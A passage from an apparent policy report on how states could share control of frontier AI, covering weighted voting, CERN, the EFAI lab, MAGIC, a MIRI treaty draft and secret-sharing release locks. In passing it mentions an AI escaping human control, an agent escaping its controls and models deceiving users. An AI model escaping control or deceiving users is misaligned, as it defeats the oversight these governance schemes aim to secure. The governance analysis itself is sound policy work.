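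If a decision needs a simple majority, L can make it alone. The other three have 16% of the votes each, 48% in total, so even together they can't pass such a decision without L or block one that L wants.

If a decision needs two thirds, L must find one ally, which brings it to 68%. The *Banzhaf index* measures how power is divided by counting how often each member is decisive across all the combinations of members that could pass a decision. A member is decisive if the others in the combination would fall short without it.

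Seven combinations can reach two thirds: L with any one of the others (three ways), L with any two of them (three ways), and all four together. L is decisive in all seven, since the others cannot reach two thirds without it. X is decisive only when L and X vote alone, because any larger combination would still reach two thirds without X. Y and Z are likewise decisive once each. Of the ten decisive positions, L has seven (70%) and each of the others has one (10%).

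The same count at other thresholds gives these results:

| Votes required | Allies L needs | L's power | Power of each other member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | None | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds | Any one | 70% | 10% |
| 75% | Any two | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | All three | 25% | 25% |

With a threshold of 85%, L and two allies fall short, with 84%. Only all four members together can pass a decision, so each is decisive in that one combination and has a quarter of the power, even though they paid for unequal shares. The weighted votes therefore produce the same unanimity rule that Urenco's Joint Committee uses.

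The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but if X always sides with L, Y and Z have no power under a two-thirds rule. The index also leaves out pressure outside the meeting, such as a threat to withdraw troops. And the power to block helps only a member that prefers inaction. At every threshold in the table, X, Y and Z cannot, even together, make the company do something that L opposes.

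### What the draft treaty leaves to a simple majority

The draft does not settle some details of how the proposed company would count votes. If all the equity counts towards the total, the United States and the eight other founders have 67%, barely more than two thirds, so they would have to be almost unanimous to pass a major decision without later members' support.

But companies would have no votes. If they bought all 23% on offer and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, enough to pass even a two-thirds vote alone.

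Forethought's main proposal would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so any four allies could block it. The draft treaty at the end of the same paper leaves out this requirement and asks only for two thirds of the votes. Allies negotiating such a treaty should insist on the founder requirement, because it protects them however the shares are counted.

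The draft lists the major decisions, which include choosing the developer, setting limits on the values trained into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, changing the treaty and enforcing the members' commitments. Every other decision needs a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. The list includes deploying a model but not later decisions about how to use it. The United States would therefore decide the escalation limit unless the members had written one into the terms of deployment.

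Enforcement is also a problem, because a two-thirds rule lets a member with 52% of the vote block action against itself. If the United States broke its promise not to violate another country's sovereignty, the allies could not outvote it. Forethought therefore proposes physical protections. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding members would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres, and the founders would divide custody of the model weights.

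### Consultation in an allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading technology companies. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led that programme, the American company Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies joined in three tiers. Allies that paid more received more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier access to the aircraft.

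The partnership would start with a pilot project. The governments would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a data centre with private partners and train one frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, they would build larger centres and eventually bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Belfield suggests putting the data centres in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. Allies could use the models through hosted access, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies under supervision.

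Belfield considers giving every member a veto, one vote each, or votes that partly depend on contributions. He expects the United States to reject all of these because they could leave it deadlocked or outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely make decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners. They could object or withdraw, so the project would need to keep most of them broadly satisfied.

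He ranks this kind of partnership above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse. For security, he ranks it second, behind a national project, and for feasibility he ranks it last. These rankings are his judgements, and some depend on the allies having influence. For example, a partnership is safer from misuse by one leader only if the allies learn about the misuse and can act on it.

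An ally's threat to withdraw would also lose force over time. Before construction, the ally could withhold its money, engineers and chip-making equipment. Once the data centre was running, an ally that left might lose access to a system it had helped pay for, while the United States kept the machines. A licensed copy might therefore give an ally more bargaining power than the right to be consulted, because the ally would still have the copy if it left.

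### Open global investment

Under a third model, called *open global investment*, one or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI, rather than a company owned by governments. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Each corporation's host government would regulate it but promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell.

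Shares could have different voting rights, which would separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions. Intelsat and the proposed AGI company do this only in part. In one example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes each. Key parties might receive founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. A single foreign country might own up to, say, 20% of the company.

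Supporters argue that this model could start quickly, because company law already exists and private investors would provide most of the money. They also think it would protect partners better than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty with a later law, while the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. If influential people in many countries owned shares, they would also have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company or an attack on it.

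They also compare it with nationalisation. A project owned by the American public would exclude about 96% of the world's people, whereas people anywhere can own company shares, though these are very unevenly spread. Poor countries could buy few shares unless charities or public funds bought them on their behalf.

Joint ownership protects investors better than users. A foreign government with 20% of Anthropic would still have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, because the American order bound the company regardless of who owned it. A constitutional right to compensation for seized property would probably not have helped, because the US government restricted use of the models without taking anyone's shares. A foreign shareholder might profit from a capability that its own country could not use.

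Supporters accept that the home state could restrict exports and that rivals such as China would probably continue their own projects. They suggest adding treaties, spreading data centres across countries, and letting several foreign governments jointly shut them down. With these additions, the company would begin to resemble Intelsat, but with more private owners.

### The majority owner and its partners

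Under any of these plans, a dominant owner may ignore the others once it has what it wants. Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Belfield notes that they had no part in the project's decisions and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

Forethought answers that Intelsat's supermajority rules gave the allies meaningful influence even while the United States had most of the votes. It also argues that allies start with more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain.

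But Forethought also recognises that the United States could stop depending on its allies if it built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would then lose their bargaining power just as the system became most valuable. In Intelsat, by contrast, the partners' technology was improving, and everyone knew that Europe would be able to ask for more in the next round of negotiations.

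The draft AGI treaty copies this interim arrangement. It requires a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI made the United States much stronger, the allies could be in a weaker bargaining position by then than when they joined. They would do better to write the later terms, such as a lower cap on the American vote, into the original treaty.

### Secrets shared among partners

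A joint project also gives more people the chance to steal or leak its technology. Belfield discusses Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the atomic bomb project. He adds that several Americans also spied on it. Keeping foreigners out would have stopped Fuchs but not the American spies.

He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies and develops military technology with them. It could require the same standards from an AI partnership, with vetted staff, restricted buildings and American control of security. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels on a widely used scale, so a government project might well be more secure than a private one. But strict rules would make it harder to recruit researchers and would slow their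 work.

Forethought suggests limiting full technical access to a few founders, or limiting membership to the Five Eyes. Sharing the technology with fewer partners would mean fewer leaks, but it would also lose some of what made Intelsat attractive, since all its members had free access to the technology. The existing trust among the Five Eyes may not be enough, since Washington withheld Mythos 5 from the other four governments in June 2026.

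Security also conflicts with the measures that would restrain the majority owner. Data centres are easier to guard if they are all in the United States, but the allies would then have no physical control over them. Spreading half of them among eight countries would give the allies some control, but spies and saboteurs would have more places to attack. Urenco's partners ran a similar risk by working in three countries, and A. Q. Khan exploited it.

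### Satellites and weapons

Communications satellites had military uses, but Intelsat was mainly a commercial network, and armed forces set up separate systems for secret communications. Intelsat's members argued about management, votes, contracts and competitors, but never had to decide whether to use the network to attack another country's power grid. In a jointly owned AGI company, the same model that members used for business could also plan military operations, control drones, break into computers and design weapons.

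Forethought accepts that AGI's greater military importance would make sharing harder, but argues that the model could still work with a small group of trusted members. It also suggests that AI might help to monitor military use of the shared models, and that states might share more readily if AI helped defenders more than attackers. Both are possible, but if a project started soon, its members would have to agree on the rules before knowing whether either was true.

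The economic comparison is more favourable. By Forethought's figures, satellite communications are worth about $23 billion a year today, while the AI market was worth more than $600 billion. If AGI could do nearly all human work, even a small share could be extremely valuable, and countries might accept unequal terms to get one. But the greater value also makes cheating more tempting, and a share of the profits does little to reassure a partner that expects to suffer retaliation for an attack it opposed.

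Suppose that states A, B, C and D from the report's opening example owned the network-attack system through a company with the draft treaty's rules, and that D had 52% of the votes. C would have a vote, a share of the profits and some influence over whether to deploy the system. Once the members had approved it for general use, D alone could order the attack on the power grid. The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty might not apply, because it covers only countries in good standing, and an enemy that had attacked a member would have lost that status.

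## CERN, the new European AI laboratory and the proposals for one world AI laboratory

The AGI company modelled on Intelsat would give most of the votes to the country that paid most. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives every member state one vote, whatever it pays. People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one in The New York Times. In December 2026 seven European states launched a joint AI laboratory that resembles CERN in some respects.

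### One vote for each state

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025. CERN operates the accelerators itself. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, collides protons in a 27-kilometre underground ring. Universities and institutes from many countries build the detectors that record the collisions, and send scientists to work on them.

Each member may send two delegates to the CERN Council but has one vote. Contributions follow national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total, though it has one of the 25 votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. The budget needs two thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. If all 25 members vote, nine can block a budget, even if they pay very little of it.

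Large contributors put up with this partly because they can leave. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that his country would withdraw to save money, but the chancellor overruled him within days. A withdrawal would reduce CERN's budget without endangering the other members, because a state that leaves can't take a collider with it or use what it has learned to attack anyone.

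CERN is an international organisation whose site straddles the French–Swiss border, and it has no home state in the way that Anthropic does. Its agreements with France and Switzerland protect its premises from interference by either government, so neither could bar all foreigners from the collider just by sending CERN a letter. The hosts still have some practical power, because CERN needs their electricity and its visitors need their visas. In late 2022, when Europe was short of energy, CERN shut down its accelerators two weeks early to save power.

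The convention also requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. Some early plans for a European laboratory had included a nuclear reactor, but the founders chose accelerators because reactors were too close to national energy and weapons programmes. CERN's members therefore avoided the hardest problem of sharing by leaving out the dangerous technology.

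Equal votes would not have solved that problem. Suppose that states A, B, C and D owned the network-attack system from the opening example and adopted CERN's voting rules, with one vote each. If A and B sided with D, their three votes out of four would be enough to approve the attack on the power grid, even under a two-thirds rule. C would be safe only if the decision required unanimity.

### The end of cooperation with Russia

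Russia was an observer on CERN's Council but never a member, and its institutes had worked with the laboratory since Soviet times. On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new collaborations with Russian institutes, but let existing work continue until the cooperation agreements expired. The agreement with Belarus, which had helped Russia invade, ended in June 2024, and the one with Russia ended on 30 November 2024.

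About 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes lost their access to CERN. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, because the Council had cut ties only with institutions. (The American directive of June 2026 instead excluded people by nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.) CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which Russia hosts and mostly funds, on the grounds that the institute is an intergovernmental body. Ukraine objected to keeping the agreement.

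The break caused trouble long before the agreements expired. Some physicists refused to sign papers alongside Russian institutes, and for about a year the collaborations circulated their results without author lists. In 2023 the collaborations agreed to list the Russian authors without naming their institutes. Russia also withheld about 40 million Swiss francs it had promised for a collider upgrade, and the other participants had to replace Russian equipment and staff.

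CERN could take more than two and a half years to separate from Russian institutions because Russian physicists could do little harm with a collider meanwhile. Its members had time to train replacements, finish papers and debate exceptions. The operator of a model that finds software flaws could hardly give a country at war that much notice. The operator might still copy CERN's distinction between institutions and nationalities, which let CERN keep people it trusted while ending its work with a government it distrusted.

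### Why open physics works

Physicists publish how a collider works, but building one still takes a tunnel and several billion francs. The results are also harmless. In 2012, two teams using different detectors at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades, and knowing its mass gave nobody a new way to cause harm. Openness also made the result more believable, since each team could check its findings against the other's and outsiders could examine both.

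Sharing the results with everyone also prevents disputes among the partners, because the Council never has to decide which members deserve them. In 1993, CERN put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented, into the public domain. After that, no member could have withdrawn the software from a country it disliked, though members had little reason to want to.

A laboratory that published the weights of a dangerous AI model would lose all control over its use. Publishing only the training method would be safer, because rivals would still have to pay for the training, but it could save them years of work. The laboratory would therefore need vetted staff and secrecy rules, as Urenco did, and would lose some of the outside checking that makes physics reliable. Much AI research could still be open. For example, a laboratory can publish a test that detects whether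 a model is deceiving its users without publishing the most capable model that failed it.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an "open, world-class, non-profit AI research lab". The lab is for projects that take too long to attract venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than a university has.

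The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form under EU law for member states that want to run digital projects together. Under the plan, the consortium will pool public computing capacity, and other states will be able to join. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, it will also be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

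An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first lines of research and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. The researchers and entrepreneurs on the committee sit as individuals and do not represent governments.

Much remains open:

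| Matter | Announced | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private support | €800 million over five years, from partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits | Each company's share, and how much of it is cash |
| Public computing | 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, still under study | Which states and sites will provide it |
| Research | Models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation, tools for science | The first programmes, and who will lead them |
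| Publication | "Open science" | Licences for results, models and weights |
| Start | Second quarter of 2027 | Further contributors |

The private contribution includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. Even if it were all cash, it would come to €160 million a year. The 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models, are equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. Leading developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands at once. The laboratory could use its yearly allowance in three months on about 46,000 GPUs, but only if a public site had that many available and the site's other users were willing to wait. Libnanews similarly says that the value of the hours depends on the machines and on whether enough of them can work together.

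EFAI's founders want it to produce scientific breakthroughs and new companies and to give researchers a reason to stay in Europe, not to hold dangerous capabilities. The plans described by the Élysée and Libnanews include no arrangements for keeping a model secret, vetting its users or deciding how far a government may use it. The founders have also chosen research areas beyond large language models, the type of system on which the cyber models of 2026 are based.

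The laboratory could still produce something dangerous by accident. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports on plans for a non-profit "European Frontier AI" laboratory, probably the same project under an earlier name. The laboratory's early priorities include AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent built to repair software could be as useful to attackers as the cyber models are. If the laboratory had already promised to publish its models, the seven states would have to break that promise or release the agent to everyone, including attackers. Without such a promise, they would still have to decide who could use the agent, with no agreed way to vote. They would do well to agree on a rule for withholding a model, and put it in the consortium's statutes, before the first large training run.

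The founders' main concern was dependence on others. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the summit that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology in the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The announcement named two founding partners, Schwarz Digits and AMD. Schwarz Digits belongs to the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, but AMD is an American chip company that must obey American export controls. Once AMD's chips were in Europe, the US government could not immediately shut the laboratory down, but it could make the next generation of chips hard to get.

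EFAI also won't replace the American cyber models soon. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that in 2025 the United States produced 59 advanced models, China 35, and Europe, including Britain, two. Von der Leyen acknowledged that Europe had fallen behind in large models and had only 5% of the world's computing capacity. She and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, argued that Europe's opportunity was in applying AI to industry. That goal is sensible given how much industry Europe has, but a ministry looking for flaws in its networks will still need a model developed elsewhere.

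### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

EFAI is much smaller than the projects that supporters of a European "CERN for AI" have had in mind, which differ from each other. CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces one version to March 2024, when the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism proposed a "CERN for AI in Science". CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, had long wanted an "AI moonshot". In February 2025 von der Leyen used the CERN comparison for a public-private plan to build very large computing centres. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's proposal arguably resembles CERN, but von der Leyen's plan is closer to a subsidy for infrastructure.

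The most developed governance plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution that member countries would ultimately control. The first members would come from the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent boards of experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deployment. CFG prefers to establish it as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for research partnerships with industry.

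The institution would have tiers of membership so that it could admit more countries later without giving all of them sensitive technology. The tiers make the plan more realistic about danger than the comparison with CERN suggests, since CERN has no secrets to protect. They would also create an inner circle like the one foreign partners complained about in June 2026, but this one would include Europeans.

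Supporters argue that a public laboratory could take research risks that companies avoid. *Frontier AI Initiative*, a comment by the think tank CFG on plans much like EFAI, argues that a non-profit can try unusual research methods because it doesn't face the pressure on companies to "release or perish". The lack of this pressure would also help with safety, since a laboratory with no product to launch could test a model for another six months.

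The comparison with CERN is doubtful. Countries share the cost of a collider because none wants to pay for it alone and companies don't want to own one. Companies already spend far more on AI than any government consortium has offered, and they compete for the chips and people a joint laboratory would need. A collider also has to be in one place, while many AI experiments can run on rented computers anywhere. A central laboratory is therefore most useful for work that companies neglect or that is too dangerous to spread across many sites.

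Safety research seems to qualify on both counts. In their 2023 survey of possible institutions, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" on the scale of CERN. They worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, where they are needed most, and that those companies might not let an international team study the models closely, for fear of losing their secrets. The second difficulty has eased a little now that leading developers have promised to admit outside evaluators, but an evaluator who works inside Anthropic is much easier to supervise than a laboratory with staff from 25 countries.

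### A body that distributes access

The same survey proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies to spread the benefits of advanced AI to countries that might otherwise miss them. It could develop models itself, or buy access from existing developers and pass it on, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, buys vaccines for poor countries.

A Collaborative that bought access in bulk would have more bargaining power than its members do separately. In 2026 SK Telecom could do little when the White House asked Anthropic to cut off its access. A Collaborative buying for 60 governments could ask for a notice period, a common complaints procedure, and a backup supplier. None of this would bind the American government, but it would make a sudden cutoff more expensive for the company and more embarrassing for Washington.

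Ho and colleagues recognised that spreading access to a powerful technology also spreads the means of misusing it, a problem that vaccines do not have. A Collaborative that shared a cyber model would need to judge which hospitals, ministries and banks could be trusted with it, and some of its member governments spy on their own journalists. It could instead share only the model's output, as Anthropic does through Claude Security. But poorer countries may lack the engineers to make the suggested repairs, so the Collaborative would have to pay for engineers as well as models.

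### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

The most ambitious proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described in an October 2023 paper. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on that work everywhere else. They would support the consortium jointly and share its benefits fairly. Developers could still build narrow AI, such as a program that reads X-rays.

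The paper is mainly a response to the fear that a very capable AI could escape human control. Companies racing each other have a reason to skip precautions, because a rival may release first. A monopoly would remove this pressure. Earlier that year, the investor Ian Hogarth had suggested a similar arrangement in the Financial Times. Researchers would build such systems on an "Island", a facility cut off from outside networks, and their work would leave only once they could show it was safe.

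A monopoly also leaves members without an alternative supplier. While the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for Mythos 5, it could use OpenAI's models. If MAGIC refused a member access, or its council could not agree on terms, that member could not turn to another supplier, and the moratorium would stop it from building its own model. The voting rules would therefore matter even more than in a company like Intelsat. A unanimity rule would let one government keep a cure or a defence from everyone, while a majority rule would let some members use the world's most powerful AI system against the wishes of the rest.

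Leaving MAGIC would also be far more serious than leaving CERN. When Spain left CERN, the other members lost its contribution. A great power that left MAGIC could restart its own training with scientists who had learned the consortium's methods. The other members would have to either let it do so, which would end the monopoly, or try to stop it by force or sanctions.

CERN's immunities work because France and Switzerland have little to gain by seizing a collider. The host of MAGIC would have much more to gain by seizing the laboratory, and no agreement would physically prevent its soldiers from entering. Putting the laboratory on an isolated island or in a neutral state would reduce the host's temptation but make the laboratory easier for others to attack.

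The paper sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws could enforce it. A government would ask these questions first, though a sketch of a goal can fairly leave them out. Miotti and several co-authors returned to some of them in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposed a joint laboratory to do the research, an international commission to set limits on AI development and a tribunal to hear disputes. Separating these roles would at least keep the laboratory from judging its own work.

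### Sharing a veto without sharing a laboratory

Governments could also agree on common limits on AI training and leave existing laboratories in place. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. This draft treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is a thousandth of the threshold in Forethought's draft for an AGI company, and well below most estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

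Members would track AI chips, gather large clusters of them in monitored facilities and check what they were used for. They would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI models. The partners would share a veto over the limits through a council, but no joint laboratory would train a powerful model for them.

This avoids several of MAGIC's problems. Nobody has to choose a host, divide the profits or agree on who may use the finished system, because there is no finished system. A veto is also less of a problem than in NATO, where it can block action that other members think urgent when they disagree about an attack. If the coalition's members disagree about raising the training limit, a veto keeps the existing limit in place, which is the treaty's purpose.

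The veto becomes a weakness if the computing limit has to fall. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, then after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 9 × 10²⁴. Members would have to lower the limit to keep restricting models of the same capability, and a state close to a breakthrough could veto the change. The treaty would work better if the limit fell automatically unless the council voted to keep it.

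The draft also requires a great deal of trust in inspection. A uranium plant is large and uses recognisable equipment, whereas AI researchers can make progress with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips. MIRI's team acknowledges that advances in AI could make the treaty's limits less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt them. It argues that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now.

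### What governments agreed in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have agreed to far less than either MAGIC or the MIRI draft requires. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

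An incident channel resembles the consultation that NATO's allies obtained, but is weaker. It lets one government warn the other that an AI agent has escaped its controls, or ask whether an attack on a power grid was deliberate. That could prevent an accidental war, but the channel gives neither government a say in what the other trains or how it uses the result.

Trump also ruled out a joint project for now. He told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. His position is a serious obstacle to MAGIC, which would require the leader to hand its advantage to a consortium, and almost as serious for the MIRI draft, which would freeze the lead instead of sharing it. A country that believed its lead was temporary might find a freeze attractive, but Trump said he meant to keep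 the United States ahead.

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. They promised an "action plan" to keep relations between the two countries stable, according to the Chinese account quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. AI chips did not come up in that account or in Trump's opening remarks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

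The US chip controls make a joint ceiling on training harder to negotiate, because China would be accepting a limit from a country that was already trying to limit it unilaterally. But the United States could also offer to loosen the controls as part of a treaty. Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Under a treaty, the United States could allow those sales earlier in return for inspections of the data centres that housed the chips.

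Xi used the wider summit to call for closer cooperation on AI, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The article gave most attention to a meeting of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin. It reported that the three jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Washington and Moscow first adopted that statement about nuclear war in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty, which lasted until 2019, to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. They let each other's inspectors check that this was done, but neither side ever had a share in the other's arsenal.

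## Building shared consent into AI systems

A release lock could prevent a state from using a shared AI capability until the required parties consented, whereas inspectors can only report that a state has broken an agreement. The permissive action links on NATO's nuclear weapons never gave the allies this control, because the United States held the whole unlock code. Partners in an AI model could each hold part of the code instead, divided using mathematics that is almost fifty years old.

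### Dividing a secret

Suppose any two of states A, B and C should be able to open a safe, but no state should be able to open it alone. Cutting the combination into three pieces would already give each state a third of the digits. Metal locks work, but the number needed soon becomes impractical as the group grows. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) cites a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, which takes 462 locks and requires each scientist to carry 252 keys.

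Shamir's method hides the secret in a line. Suppose the secret is 7 and someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each state receives the height at a different point. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so each height is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 11.

| State | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
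| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

If A and B compare shares, they see the height go from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. One step back from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. A and C, or B and C, can recover it too.

A learns nothing about the secret from its own share. A would hold a 10 if the secret were 7 and the slope 3, but also if the secret were 6 and the slope 4, or the secret 0 and the slope 10. Each of the 11 possible secrets gives a 10 with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so a share of 10 is equally likely whatever the secret is. To require more than two shares, Shamir replaces the line with a curve that has more random terms. To hide a longer secret, he replaces 11 with a larger prime.

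The method also works when membership changes. The partners can issue new shares without changing the secret, and old shares do not combine with new ones. A state that leaves is then left with a useless share, as long as the others have destroyed their old ones.

### From the key to the running model

An operator could encrypt a model's weights, divide the key among its partners and destroy the original. Nobody could then read the stored weights until enough partners contributed their shares. But the operator trained the model, so it had the weights before encrypting them. The partners would have to trust that it kept no unencrypted copy, because no mathematical proof can rule one out.

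Another limit of secret sharing is that it gives partners a say in whether the model starts, but not in what it does afterwards. Once the partners combine their shares into the key and unlock the weights, the operator's machines hold weights they can use. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, explains that even in the most protected mode of Nvidia's recent AI chips, the weights sit unencrypted in the chip's main memory. The chip controls who may read them, but encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much.

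Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without assembling it in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls the aim "shared model governance", where training or running a model requires every party's agreement. One approach uses cryptography that lets several parties compute together without revealing their data to each other, but it adds far too much computation for a frontier model.

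*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested a simpler approach, in which each party holds some of the weights. It measured how much training one party would need to restore the model's performance using its own part and all the training data. Rebuilding was harder for systems that had learned to play games than for systems that recognised images. The difficulty depended more on which weights were missing than on how many, so a party with a third of the weights might have much less than a third of the power over the model. These models were small by today's standards. A frontier developer would also have the data, chips and staff to rebuild a missing part, though for an expensive model this could take long enough for the delay to matter.

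If the parts of a model ran in different countries, each partner could stop the model by switching off its own machines. A signal takes almost a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and back, and it would normally have to make that trip for every token the model produced, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take more than a minute. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also warns that if the partners shut down their parts too often, the system becomes useless and nobody has a reason to share it.

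### Divided keys in practice

The internet already depends on a key that people in several countries control together. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, uses it to vouch for the directory that computers consult to find websites. The key is stored in a device that destroys its contents if anyone tries to open it. According to a 2020 ICANN presentation, seven outsiders each have a smart card, and the device needs three of the cards to work.

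In April 2020 the pandemic kept the cardholders from travelling to California. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the holders passed the secure items in their care to ICANN staff and took part by video, and the staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. At a workshop that June, ICANN (2020) said it had designed its facilities to let it use the key in a disaster without the minimum number of holders, but that nobody had clearly defined when this was allowed. It had also drilled open the deposit boxes of two holders who had resigned.

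This did no harm because everyone wanted the signatures, but states that disagreed with the operator about an attack would have to worry about the drill. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) analyses a similar weakness in company software. If one party controls how people recover lost passwords, it can impersonate the other approvers, so a rule that requires two approvals out of three in effect requires only one.

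A system that requires every party's key can also fail if one party loses its key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to void the election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier 2025) reports that the association would vote again under a rule requiring only two of the three parts. That protects against one lost part, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

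### Secure chips and remote checks

Newer hardware could give partners some control after the key has been assembled. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. In *remote attestation*, the chip measures the software started inside this environment and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone in another country can check the signature to confirm which program is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this technology now covers several linked AI chips as well as the main processor.

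With these tools, partners could build a release lock like this:

1. They agree on a program that runs the model, applies its safeguards and keeps a record of use. Each partner inspects the code.
2. The operator starts the program, and the chips sign a measurement of it.
3. Each partner's server compares the measurement with the agreed program and, if they match, sends its share of the key in encrypted form.
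4. The protected part of the machine combines the shares and unlocks the weights.
5. After a day, say, the program deletes the key unless enough partners renew their consent.

Under such a scheme, state D could not secretly swap the program for one without safeguards. C could also withdraw its consent later, which simple secret sharing does not allow. But attestation identifies only the program, so if the program permits searches for flaws in power-grid software, C cannot tell whether D means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

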